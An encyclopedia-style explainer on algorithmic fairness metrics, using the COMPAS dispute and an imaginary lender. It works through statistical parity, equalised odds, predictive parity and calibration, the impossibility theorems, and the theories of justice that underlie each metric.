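# Moral disagreement over fairness metrics, and why users judge a provider's system unfair

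## Fairness metrics, providers and users

A fairness metric is a number that an analyst computes from an automated system's decisions and compares across groups, such as men and women or Black and white defendants, to judge whether the system is fair. Courts, banks, employers and welfare offices use such systems to predict who will commit another crime, repay a loan or do well in a job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* cites a 2021 survey of eleven metrics, several of them closely related. A system can pass one metric and fail another on the same data. Much of the research on the subject grew out of a public dispute in 2016 over a system that did this.

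### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a risk-assessment tool that the American company Northpointe, now Equivant, sells to criminal justice agencies. A defendant answers a questionnaire, and the software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10 without using race as an input. A judge may consult the scores when deciding, for instance, whether to release the defendant before trial.

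In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published an audit of the tool in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. Through a public records request, reporters obtained the scores of everyone whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the pretrial cases and searched court and jail records for new arrests. A new arrest within two years counted as reoffending, which matched Northpointe's own guide to the score. Any score above 4 counted as a prediction that the person would reoffend, although COMPAS itself labels 5 to 7 "medium" and only 8 to 10 "high". The final comparison covered 7,214 people, most of them Black or white:

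| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher score, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Higher score, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica's main finding was that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given a higher-risk score to 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants (45%) but only 349 of the 1,488 white defendants (23%). Among people who did reoffend, the tool had wrongly rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

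Northpointe defended the tool by grouping defendants by score instead of by outcome, and ProPublica's own table supports the company. Of the 2,174 Black defendants with a higher-risk score, 63% reoffended; of the 854 white defendants with such a score, 59% did. A higher-risk score therefore meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for either race. In a remark quoted in ProPublica's reply, the company dismissed the error rates as of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". The remark has some merit. A judge sees a score and cannot know who will reoffend, so the useful figure is the share of high scorers who go on to do so. A defendant who will not reoffend worries instead about the chance that the tool will flag him anyway. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective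 and biased from the defendant's.

Both sides' arithmetic was correct, but they divided the same counts by different totals. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) attributes their disagreement to what fairness requires of criminal justice, since they did not dispute how the tool performed. Chouldechova (2017) reanalysed the data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and confirmed both findings. Some critics had said that ProPublica should have set its cut-off higher, at 7, but Chouldechova found a large gap in error rates there too. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk. Chouldechova also proved that an imperfect tool cannot satisfy both sides when the groups reoffend at different rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved the same for a closely related set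 of conditions in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified an error in how ProPublica had built its two-year data set, which inflated the overall share of reoffenders from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects the 63% and 59% figures that Northpointe's defence relies on. It has little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

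A deeper problem is that both sides of the COMPAS debate measured reoffending by arrests. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) point out that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. Defenders of COMPAS attribute the unequal error rates to a higher rate of reoffending among Black defendants. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that rearrest figures reflect racial disparities in policing, an objection that applies to both sides' figures.

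### The metrics and their formulas

Statisticians arrange counts like these in a confusion matrix, a table that compares a system's predictions with the actual outcomes. "Positive" means that the system predicts the trait, whether or not the trait is desirable.

| | Predicted to have the trait | Predicted to lack the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Has the trait | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
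| Lacks the trait | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

An imaginary lender approves the applicants it predicts will repay a loan. Groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each. In group A, 500 applicants would repay. The lender approves 500, of whom 400 repay, so TP = 400, FP = 100, FN = 100 and TN = 400. In group B, 200 applicants would repay. The lender approves 200, of whom 160 repay, so TP = 160, FP = 40, FN = 40 and TN = 760.

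The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the trait, or (TP + FN) divided by everyone in the group. Here it is 50% in A and 20% in B. (In the Broward County data it was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.) The base rate is a fact about the applicants and the lender cannot change it by deciding differently, at least not in the short run. The metrics, by contrast, depend on the lender's decisions:

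| Metric | Quantity that must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% | No |
| Equal false positive rates | FP / (FP + TN) | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% | No |
| Equal opportunity | TP / (TP + FN) | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% | Yes |
| Equalised odds | Both TP / (TP + FN) and FP / (FP + TN) | 80% and 20% | 80% and 5% | No |
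| Predictive parity | TP / (TP + FP) | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% | Yes |
| Calibration within groups | At each score, the share who have the trait, which must also match the score | Depends on the scores | Depends on the scores | Open |

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, holds when the same share of each group receives the decision, whatever happens afterwards. A lender who foresaw every repayment would still fail this test, because they would approve 500 people in A and 200 in B. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected to statistical parity partly for this reason and proposed two alternatives that a perfect predictor always passes.

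One of these, equal opportunity, holds when the system correctly identifies the same share of people with the trait in each group. Creditworthy applicants have an 80% chance of a loan in both A and B, so the lender meets this standard. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates. The lender fails here because applicants who would default have a 20% chance of a loan in A and a 5% chance in B.

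The false positive rate is easy to get wrong. Its denominator is everyone who lacks the trait, FP + TN, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides false positives by everyone predicted to have the trait, FP + TP. ProPublica makes the same mistake in its reply to Northpointe when it says that 45% of Black "higher risk defendants" were misclassified. With that denominator, the COMPAS figures are 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants, which no longer support ProPublica's complaint. FP / (FP + TP) is 100% minus Northpointe's measure, so anyone who makes this mistake is unknowingly comparing the groups by Northpointe's measure rather than ProPublica's.

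Which outcome the analyst labels positive also matters. In Broward County, a false positive was a person wrongly marked as dangerous, while for the lender it is a person who receives a loan and will not repay it. For applicants, the lender's harsher mistake is the false negative, which denies a loan to someone who would have repaid it. Hardt and colleagues accounted for this by defining equal opportunity around the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan. If the advantaged outcome for a defendant is staying free of arrest, ProPublica's complaint about false positives is a complaint about unequal opportunity.

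Predictive parity, Northpointe's measure, holds when the same share of each group's members predicted to have the trait actually have it. Four in five approved applicants repay in both groups, so a loan officer has no reason to consider an approval in B riskier than one in A.

Calibration within groups is the counterpart of predictive parity for systems that produce a score. By Kleinberg and colleagues' definition, 70% of the people in each group to whom the system assigns a 70% probability of having a trait should have it, and likewise for every other score. The lender's yes-or-no decisions alone do not show whether it meets this condition. Among refused applicants, 100 of 500 in A would have repaid (20%), but only 40 of 800 in B (5%). If the lender gave one score to everyone it approved and a lower one to everyone it refused, the score for refused applicants would be wrong for at least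 one group, and calibration would fail even though predictive parity holds. If it scored refused applicants at 20% in A and 5% in B, and approved applicants in both groups at 80%, calibration would hold.

Conversely, scores can be calibrated without satisfying predictive parity, as Chouldechova notes. Suppose a second lender has perfectly calibrated scores and approves everyone at 60% or above. If its approved applicants in one group all score 90% and those in the other all score 60%, their repayment rates will be 90% and 60%.

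All of these metrics depend only on the predictions, the true outcomes and group membership. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious". Two lenders with the same four counts in each group score the same, even if one relied on applicants' income and the other on their postcodes, or if one explained its refusals and the other sent a form letter.

### Who decides, and who judges the decision

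A provider is the company or public body that builds or runs a system and decides which metric it should meet. The EU's AI Act divides this role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "provider" as one that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a "deployer" as one that uses a system under its own authority. The two can often be treated together when discussing the choice of metric, since a company may design a tool around one metric and an agency may then adopt the tool, whether or not it examines that choice.

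A user is anyone who uses the system or is subject to its decisions. In Broward County, users include both the judge who read the score and the defendant who received it, and their interests differ. "Decision subject" covers only people in the defendant's position.

Perceived fairness is how fair people judge a system to be, which may not match how fair it is. A refused applicant in group B doesn't see the rates in the table above, but she knows that the lender turned her down, what reasons it gave her, if any, and perhaps that it turns down four in five people from her group. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* that people judge a system mainly by their own understanding of how it works, which may be incomplete or wrong, and that they also consider whether they get an explanation, are treated with respect and can contest a decision.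 On this account, a system can satisfy its chosen metric and still seem unfair to the people it affects. The framework is at an early, theoretical stage, and its authors have not yet tested it.

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) distinguish legitimacy from fairness. Legitimacy concerns whether someone should hold power over others, including whether a provider has the right to make a decision at all, and fairness concerns how they use that power. In their example, Northpointe gained influence over pretrial detention by designing the COMPAS score. That influence had previously belonged to the state, and nobody had authorised the company as a legislature authorises a court. Our lender may be in a better position. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that firms may need no new justification for using powers the law already grants them, such as setting the terms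 of a loan.

"Legitimate" has two senses, which writers on automated decisions often confuse. In the normative sense, a provider is legitimate if it has the right to decide. In the descriptive sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces to the sociologist Max Weber, a provider is legitimate if people believe it has that right. This second sense is called perceived legitimacy, and surveys can measure it. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) asked people about decisions that firms make by algorithm, but expressly declined to argue that the practice is justified. People can be wrong about whether an organization is legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt mention Enron and Volkswagen, which the public regarded as upstanding companies until their misconduct came to light.

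People can also judge a system's fairness and its legitimacy differently. The political philosopher John Rawls held that an institution may be legitimate and yet unjust, and an applicant in group B could similarly think that the lender chose the wrong metric but had the right to choose it. Other people object to the system's existence, and no choice of metric will resolve their objection. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of facial analysis software. Equalising its error rates between racial groups does nothing for someone who fears that the authorities will use it for oppression.

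*Measurement and Fairness* (2019) treats the two sides' metrics in the COMPAS dispute as measurements of two different ideas of fairness. If that is right, better data alone would not have ended the dispute. That leaves the questions of what moral views lead people to prefer one metric to another, and whether argument, evidence or some agreed procedure could bring them to settle on the same one. Providers have to pick a metric before these questions are answered, which raises the further question of how their choice affects their standing with users who would have picked differently.

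## Why the metrics cannot all be met at once

The imaginary lender meets equal opportunity and predictive parity, but its false positive rates differ between groups. It cannot equalize them by moving its cut-offs without failing a metric it now meets, because for a group with a given base rate, the rates that the metrics compare constrain one another.

### The identity behind the conflict

Let p be a group's base rate. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of positive predictions that are right, which predictive parity equalises, and let TPR (true positive rate) be the share of true cases that the system finds, which equal opportunity equalises. In a group of N people, pN have the trait, so the true positives number TPR × pN. False positives stand to true positives in the ratio (1 − PPV) to PPV, so multiplying the true positives by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the false positives. Dividing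 these by the (1 − p)N people who lack the trait gives the false positive rate (FPR), in an identity that Chouldechova set out in 2017:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, in group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, in group B. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the whole difference comes from p/(1 − p), the odds that a member of the group has the trait. As long as the lender keeps PPV and TPR equal across the groups, A's false positive rate will be four times B's.

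The lender could equalise the false positive rates by giving up equal TPR or equal PPV. If it kept PPV at 80% and cut A's false positive rate to 5%, it could approve only 25 defaulters and 100 repayers in A. A creditworthy applicant would then have a 20% chance of a loan in A, compared with 80% in B. If it kept TPR at 80% and raised B's false positive rate to 20%, it would approve 160 repayers and 160 defaulters in B. Half of the approved borrowers in B would then default, compared with a fifth in A. For the same reason, COMPAS had to have unequal error rates at any cut-off where it satisfied predictive parity.

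The identity allows one exception, when PPV is 100%, because the middle factor is then zero whatever the base rate. A lender that approved half of the creditworthy applicants in each group and no defaulters would meet both predictive parity and equalised odds, even though it turned away 350 people who would have repaid. The theorem for risk scores rules out this exception because it also covers the scores of the people the lender refuses.

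### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg and colleagues considered systems that give each person a probability of having some trait, and they set three conditions. The scores must be calibrated within each group. People who have the trait must receive the same average score in both groups ("balance for the positive class"), and so must people who lack it ("balance for the negative class"). The balance conditions are analogous to equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

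The lender's figures are enough to show why. If 70% of the people who score 70% have the trait, their scores add up to the number of them who have it. The same holds at every other score, so calibration forces the scores of a whole group to add up to the number of its members who would repay: 500 in A and 200 in B. Let x be the average score of people who would default and y the average score of people who would repay. The balance conditions require the same x and y in both groups:

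Group A: 500x + 500y = 500

Group B: 800x + 200y = 200

The equation for A gives y = 1 − x and the equation for B gives y = 1 − 4x. Both hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, so every defaulter must score 0% and every repayer 100%. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions. The simplest is to give everyone the base rate as their score, which meets all three conditions but does not help the lender distinguish between applicants.

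The proof applies to scores from any source, so a loan officer who estimated the probabilities by hand would face the same limit.

### What statistical parity costs

Statistical parity conflicts with the other metrics too. The lender's calibrated scores must average 50% in A and 20% in B, so the two groups' scores must differ. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a short proof that, when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three standards: the same scores in both groups, the same scores among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score.

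For yes-or-no decisions, statistical parity and predictive parity can both be met, but meeting both can make the decisions worse. Suppose the lender keeps its 700 approvals and gives each group 350. Only 200 people in B would repay, so even with perfect foresight at least 150 approvals there end in default, and PPV cannot exceed 57%. In A, the lender could give all 350 loans to people who would repay, but that would violate predictive parity. To match B, the lender must approve 150 defaulters in A as well, while turning away 300 of the 500 people who would repay. Defaults rise from 140 to 300, although the lender now knows exactly who will default. Applicants who would repay have a 40% chance of a loan in A and a 100% chance in B. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the general rule that the two metrics can hold together only if the groups' true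 positive rates are in inverse proportion to their base rates.

Statistical parity and equalised odds are harder to combine. If both groups have the same TPR, the same FPR and the same approval rate, then

(base rate of A − base rate of B) × (TPR − FPR) = 0

With unequal base rates, TPR must therefore equal FPR, so the system selects people who have the trait no more often than people who lack it. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate this with a bank that preselects mortgage applications for closer study. In their example, a third of 6,000 experienced workers and a tenth of 2,000 young workers repay on time. Each cell gives the figure for experienced workers and then for young workers:

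| Selection rule | Share of all applicants selected | Share of repayers selected | Share of non-repayers selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three rates equal | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Equalised odds only | 43%, 34% | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% |
| Statistical parity and equal opportunity | 30%, 30% | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% |

Only the first rule meets every test, and the bank could replace it with a lottery.

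The conflict matters in practice because public bodies can check statistical parity without knowing anyone's true outcome. Bargh and colleagues at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre report that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires an equivalent check when an organisation uses profiling to pick people for investigation. An organisation that passes this check while base rates differ has unequal error rates, unless its selection is no better than chance. It will not see this inequality if it never learns the true outcomes.

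### What approximate equality allows

Few providers insist on exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can nearly meet all three of their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, but they stated the theorem without a figure for "nearly". In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate that satisfy Chouldechova's identity when each rate may differ between groups by at most five percentage points. Many combinations remained when base rates differed by 10 points, and in some cases when they differed by 20.

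They then examined five real data sets, which gave 32 pairings of an outcome with an attribute such as sex or race. For each pairing, they looked for a selection of people that would keep all three rates close across groups, and such a selection existed for all but 3. The size of the base-rate gap did not by itself determine whether one existed. No selection worked for rural and urban pupils' results in a Ukrainian school test in German, where the base rates were 27% and 9%. For travel times by race in American census data, the gap was slightly larger but the rates were closer to 50%, and selections covering 5% to 55% of the people worked.

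The search used the true outcomes, which a lender does not have when it decides. Bell and colleagues therefore showed that acceptable selections exist, but not how to train a model that finds one. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) partly address this in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*. Their method adjusts the outputs of a trained model, and in their experiments it improved statistical parity, equalised odds and predictive parity at the same time, with little loss of performance.

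With a five-point tolerance, our lender has at least two ways to comply. It could lend much less, approving 150 people in A, of whom 120 repay, and 60 in B, of whom 48 repay. PPV would stay at 80% in both groups, TPR would fall to 24% in both, and the false positive rates would be 6% in A and 1.5% in B. Or better information might let it approve the same 560 repayers as before but only 30 defaulters in A and 12 in B. The false positive rates would again be 6% and 1.5%, but PPV would rise to 93% in both groups and TPR would stay at 80%.

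In both cases a defaulter in A remains four times as likely to get a loan as a defaulter in B. The lender complies only because the tolerance is set in percentage points, and it would fail a tolerance set as a ratio. American employment regulators use a ratio for selection rates. Under their four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's counts as evidence of adverse impact (Narla, 2026, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*). How much it helps to meet the metrics only approximately therefore also depends on how we choose to measure the remaining gap.

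Matsui Smola and Smola give a minimum for the gaps in any useful system. For a yes-or-no decision, the gap in approval rates plus the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR must be at least the base-rate gap multiplied by TPR − FPR in either group. For our lender, group B gives the higher minimum, which is 30% of 75 points, or 22.5 points. The lender's actual gaps total 45 points, with 30 in approval rates and 15 in FPR. A provider in this position cannot attribute all of its disparity to mathematics, although it may lack the information to reach the minimum.

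### How often metrics disagree on real models

The theorems do not show how often switching metrics would change an auditor's verdict. Alsayed (2026) tried to measure this for face recognition in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*. The study compared accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate across four groups for FaceNet, a model used to check whether two photographs showed the same person. An index summarised how differently the three measures scored and ranked the groups, with 0 meaning full agreement. It ranged from 1.10 to 1.14 across five decision thresholds, and from 0.99 to 1.05 for a second model, ArcFace. Alsayed concluded that reporting a single metric is not enough.

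This study is weak evidence for its conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. The photographs had no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names. Alsayed did not test statistical parity or predictive parity. The study includes only one set of group results, and all three measures rank the groups in the same order from best to worst. The index may be high only because high accuracy is good and a high error rate is bad, and Alsayed describes no step that corrects for this. The formula gives about 0.9 for the printed results, but about 0.02 if accuracy is first converted to an error rate. The printed results also contain an error, since a group with error rates of 5% and 3% cannot have an accuracy of 90%.

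Narla provides a better test, reporting gaps in statistical parity and equalised odds for 21 combinations of model and data set, in fields from criminal justice to health care. Narla treats a statistical-parity gap below 0.1 as broadly acceptable. If the same limit is applied to equalised odds, each of the 21 uncorrected models either passes on both metrics or fails on both. But the size of the gap can depend on the metric. One model of law students' bar results had a gap of 0.33 on statistical parity and 0.54 on equalised odds. Some of the larger gaps come from very small groups. Excluding the seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant from the test data reduces the equalised-odds gap of one model using COMPAS data from 1.00 to 0.30.

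Other work finds that many metrics are correlated. *Fair Enough* (2021) computed 30 of them on seven data sets, grouped the correlated ones into clusters and proposed keeping one from each. Metrics conflict more when developers try to make a model fairer. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) tested 17 methods, which significantly improved the fairness metrics in 46% of cases on average. Methods that narrowed the difference in error rates often made the other three metrics worse. Trade-offs are therefore common, but improving one metric does not always worsen another. For example, when our lender obtained better information, it narrowed the gap in false positive rates and kept PPV and TPR equal.

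A real conflict between fairness metrics may still matter little to the people affected. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* compares two versions of UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infections. The versions differed significantly on equal opportunity but were similar in how much patients in each group benefited from the resulting decisions.

### Whether the theorems make fairness impossible

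Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend a metric, and their proof could not support a recommendation. The theorems show that a provider facing unequal base rates must choose among the metrics, but they take those base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops that assumption. If people change their behaviour in response to how a system classifies them, the system partly determines the base rates.

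Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, object to the phrase "impossibility of fairness". They argue that the proofs rule out only a perfect balance of three particular statistics, whereas fairness is a broader social ideal. They also worry that the phrase encourages resignation, since people who think no system can be fair may conclude that every choice of metric is as good as any other.

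Their logical point is sound. The theorems rule out fairness only if fairness requires meeting all the conditions at once. Someone who thinks it requires only predictive parity can already call our lender fair. Equal statistics are also not enough for fairness. The lottery-like rule in the mortgage example treats both groups alike but rejects 70% of the people who would repay. Narla describes a model for predicting loan defaults that flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest. A correction brought the ratio close to 1, but the corrected model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from under 4%. Only 20% actually defaulted. Part of the rise in predicted defaults came from a simultaneous change in how the model's thresholds were set, but someone looking only at the ratio would have missed the rise entirely.

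Matsui Smola and Smola reach a similar conclusion mathematically. They prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a system that passes any finite list of metrics will still fail some other possible metric, even when base rates are equal. This is a good reason to distrust a checklist. It does not show that every system is unfair to someone, because the proof treats every statistical difference as a potential complaint, including differences that nobody would think unfair.

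The objection is less effective against a person who believes that people are owed each condition. That person sides with both the judge and the defendant in the COMPAS dispute, and must also accept that an imperfect system will violate at least one condition while base rates differ. Green and Hu want democratic deliberation to have as large a part in such decisions as technical analysis, but a public vote could not make a lender satisfy every metric on today's applicants. Citizens could vote for a policy that narrows the difference in base rates, or against using predictions at all. Green later argued in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) for looking beyond the formal metrics.

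Green and Hu read the theorems as showing that there are "no easy answers", not that there is no right answer. The theorems are consistent with this reading but do not prove that a right answer exists. Whether a provider may drop one of the conditions depends on what it owes the people it judges.

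## The moral assumptions behind each metric

A provider that adopts a fairness metric takes a position, knowingly or not, on what it owes people. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2022), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, tried to make such positions explicit by breaking the choice of a metric into separate moral questions. A companion paper, *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022), proved that the standard metrics all follow from particular answers to these questions.

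### Four questions that determine a metric

The framework's four questions about fairness are what counts as a benefit, which groups to compare, what gives a person a claim to the benefit, and what pattern of distribution is just. Two further questions are what the provider gains and how much of that gain it should give up for fairness.

An analyst settles what counts as a benefit by scoring what each outcome does for the person affected. A loan application has four possible outcomes, and Hertweck and colleagues suggest illustrative scores: +10 for someone who gets a loan and repays it, −5 for someone who gets one and defaults, −1 for someone refused who would have repaid, and 0 for someone refused who would have defaulted. Membership in the groups being compared should plausibly cause some of the inequality, directly or indirectly, as race does in a racist society and the first letter of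 a person's name, which Alsayed used to group photographs, does not. A person's claim to a benefit rests on whatever feature justifies giving one person more than another, such as need, contribution or responsibility for a choice. The just pattern may be equality, or it may allow some inequality, for instance when that helps the worst-off group.

All the standard metrics assume that the just pattern is equality. They require that

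average benefit in group A, among people with a given claim = average benefit in group B, among people with the same claim

They differ in what they treat as the benefit and the claim. The imaginary lender's figures show how much this matters:

| Benefit | Who has a claim | Group A | Group B | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a loan | Every applicant | 50% | 20% | Statistical parity |
| Getting a loan | Applicants who would repay | 80% | 80% | Equal opportunity |
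| Getting a loan | Repayers and defaulters, each compared with their own kind | 80% and 20% | 80% and 5% | Equalised odds |
| Getting a loan and repaying it | Every applicant | 40% | 16% | None of the standard ones |
| Getting a loan and repaying it | Approved applicants | 80% | 80% | Predictive parity |

If every applicant has an equal claim to a loan, the right metric is statistical parity. If only applicants who would repay have a claim, it is equal opportunity. If a loan helps only borrowers who repay it, and every applicant has a claim to that help, the lender should compare the share of all applicants who get a loan and repay it, which is 40% in A and 16% in B. No metric in common use measures this share, and even a lender that predicted repayment perfectly would fail the comparison, at 50% and 20%.

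Predictive parity is unusual because the provider's own decision gives people their claim to it. It can still have a moral point, because detaining a defendant who would not have reoffended is a worse wrong than detaining one who would. In Broward County, people with a higher-risk COMPAS score had a similar chance of being wronged in this way regardless of race. But this comparison leaves out how likely a defendant who would not reoffend is to get such a score, which was ProPublica's concern.

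According to Baumann and colleagues, a bank that adopts equal opportunity for men and women assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone, that only people who would repay have a claim, and that equality is right even if it leaves both sexes worse off. Each assumption is open to dispute. A loan may help someone who later defaults, or the default may do harm that the bank ought to count. A refusal is also worse for some people than for others. On the scores above, creditworthy applicants gain 7.8 points on average in both A and B. If each refusal took 3 points from a creditworthy applicant in B instead of 1, because fewer other lenders would accept them, the average in B would fall to 7.4, and the two groups would benefit unequally despite equal approval rates.

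### The conceptions of justice and what they imply

In *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017), Reuben Binns argued that "fairness" in this field is best understood as a placeholder for a variety of egalitarian ideas. Political philosophers have developed those ideas, and some rivals to them, in detail:

| Conception | What people are owed | Test that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Formal equal treatment | Assessment on relevant qualifications only | No use of race or sex as an input |
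| Desert | Reward in proportion to effort or contribution | Equal approval rates among people with the same legitimate record, or equal opportunity |
| Rawls's fair equality of opportunity | The same prospects for the same talent and willingness to use it | Equalised odds or statistical parity |
| Luck egalitarianism | No disadvantage from circumstances they did not choose | Statistical parity, or possibly predictive parity |
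| Priority to the worst off | The best attainable position for whoever has least | Highest average benefit for the worst-off group |
| Sufficiency | Enough | A minimum level of benefit |
| Relational equality | Standing as an equal in dealings with others | No metric directly |

Formal equal treatment is an easy standard for a provider to meet. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) equates it with removing attributes such as race and sex from the data. COMPAS meets this standard, since race is not an input. A hiring tool that required men and women to have the same degree would also meet it, even in a country where prejudice kept women out of university. The metrics in the lender's table do not take into account which inputs a system uses, so they cannot test for formal equal treatment.

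Heidari and colleagues say libertarians demand even less, allowing a firm to use any algorithm and any information, including race, provided it violates nobody's rights. Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, interprets libertarianism as letting a system reproduce the inequality that already exists in base rates but not enlarge it. His formula compares ratios, and our lender fails it because A's false positive rate is 4 times B's while its base rate is only 2.5 times B's. The lender would pass if the formula compared differences, since its false positive rates differ by 15 percentage points and its base rates by 30. Baumann and colleagues doubt that a metric can express the best-known libertarian theory, Robert Nozick's entitlement theory. Under that theory, a distribution is just if people acquired their holdings justly, and a table of outcomes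 does not show how they acquired them.

Libertarians and desert theorists both reward contribution, but they disagree about luck. In Leben's example, Alice puts $3 into a joint venture and Bob puts in $2, so a libertarian gives Alice three-fifths of the proceeds. If Alice worked for only $1 of her stake while Bob worked for all of his, a desert theorist gives Bob two-thirds. For predictions, a desert theory requires equal rates among people who are alike in the factors for which they deserve credit or blame. In a parole decision, these might include earlier convictions but not the parents' education, even if it predicted reoffending very accurately. It is hard to say which factors are legitimate. Leben suggests that the broadest answer is to count everyone who actually has the trait, such as being qualified for the job, which gives equal opportunity.

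Leben also describes a view on which the provider's main duty is to avoid making people worse off than they were. It requires equal false positive rates for punishments and equal false negative rates for help, so it supports ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS, and our lender meets its requirement. Leben objects that the view permits any amount of inequality in who benefits from mistakes. For example, dangerous white prisoners could go free by error far more often than dangerous Black ones. Leben also objects that the view depends on whose losses count, since the release of a dangerous prisoner harms other people.

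John Rawls held that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects of a desirable position, whatever their social background. To apply this to predictions, Heidari and colleagues subtract the benefit that a person's accountable features justify from the benefit the person actually gets. Among people with the same justified benefit, the remainder must have the same distribution in every group. The resulting metric depends on how justified benefit is defined. If it is the true outcome, so that people who would repay a loan should get one and people who would default should not, the metric is equalised odds. If it is the same for everyone, the metric is statistical parity. A different measure of benefit yields equal accuracy, which Heidari and colleagues criticise because it treats overpaying an employee the same as underpaying one. A follower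 of Rawls must therefore decide how far repayment reflects talent and effort, and how far it reflects background, before choosing a metric for the lender.

Luck egalitarians hold that people should bear the results of their choices but not of their circumstances. The economist John Roemer adds that circumstances affect how much effort people make, so we should measure a person's effort against that of others in the same circumstances. Heidari and colleagues illustrate how this differs from Rawls's view with four job applicants. Alice and Bob have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. On Rawls's view Alice should have the same prospects as Bob, but on Roemer's she should have the same prospects as Ben, because she and Ben are each the better educated applicant of their sex.

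Applied to our lender, Roemer's rule leads to statistical parity. If applicants at each percentile of group A have the same chance of a loan as those at the same percentile of group B, the groups' overall approval rates must be equal. Heidari and colleagues instead derive predictive parity, by using the system's prediction as a proxy for what a person is accountable for. They compare this to drunk driving, where the law punishes drivers for the risk they take even though only some of them crash. But their proof treats the two possible predictions as the only two ranks. At our lender, an applicant at the 60th percentile gets a loan in group A but is refused in group B, so people with equal ranks can receive different predictions. The argument linking luck egalitarianism to predictive parity therefore seems weaker than the one linking it to statistical parity.

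People who give priority to the worst off judge a distribution differently from egalitarians. On the illustrative scores, the average applicant gains 3.4 points in group A and 1.36 in group B. An egalitarian objects to the gap. Someone who follows the maximin rule, which maximises the position of whoever has least, asks only whether another lending policy would raise the lower figure. The best-known version of maximin is Rawls's difference principle, which he ranked below fair equality of opportunity. Prioritarians take a milder view and maximise a weighted sum in which the worse-off group's benefit counts for more.

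Hertweck and colleagues tried maximin on a German data set of loan applicants, comparing men and women who would repay. The most profitable policy left women worse off than men. The policy best for the worse-off sex gave a loan to everyone who could repay it, but would have bankrupted the bank. Several policies in between did well on fairness and were still profitable. The researchers present this as a simplified illustration, since they chose the scores themselves and ignored the bank's running costs.

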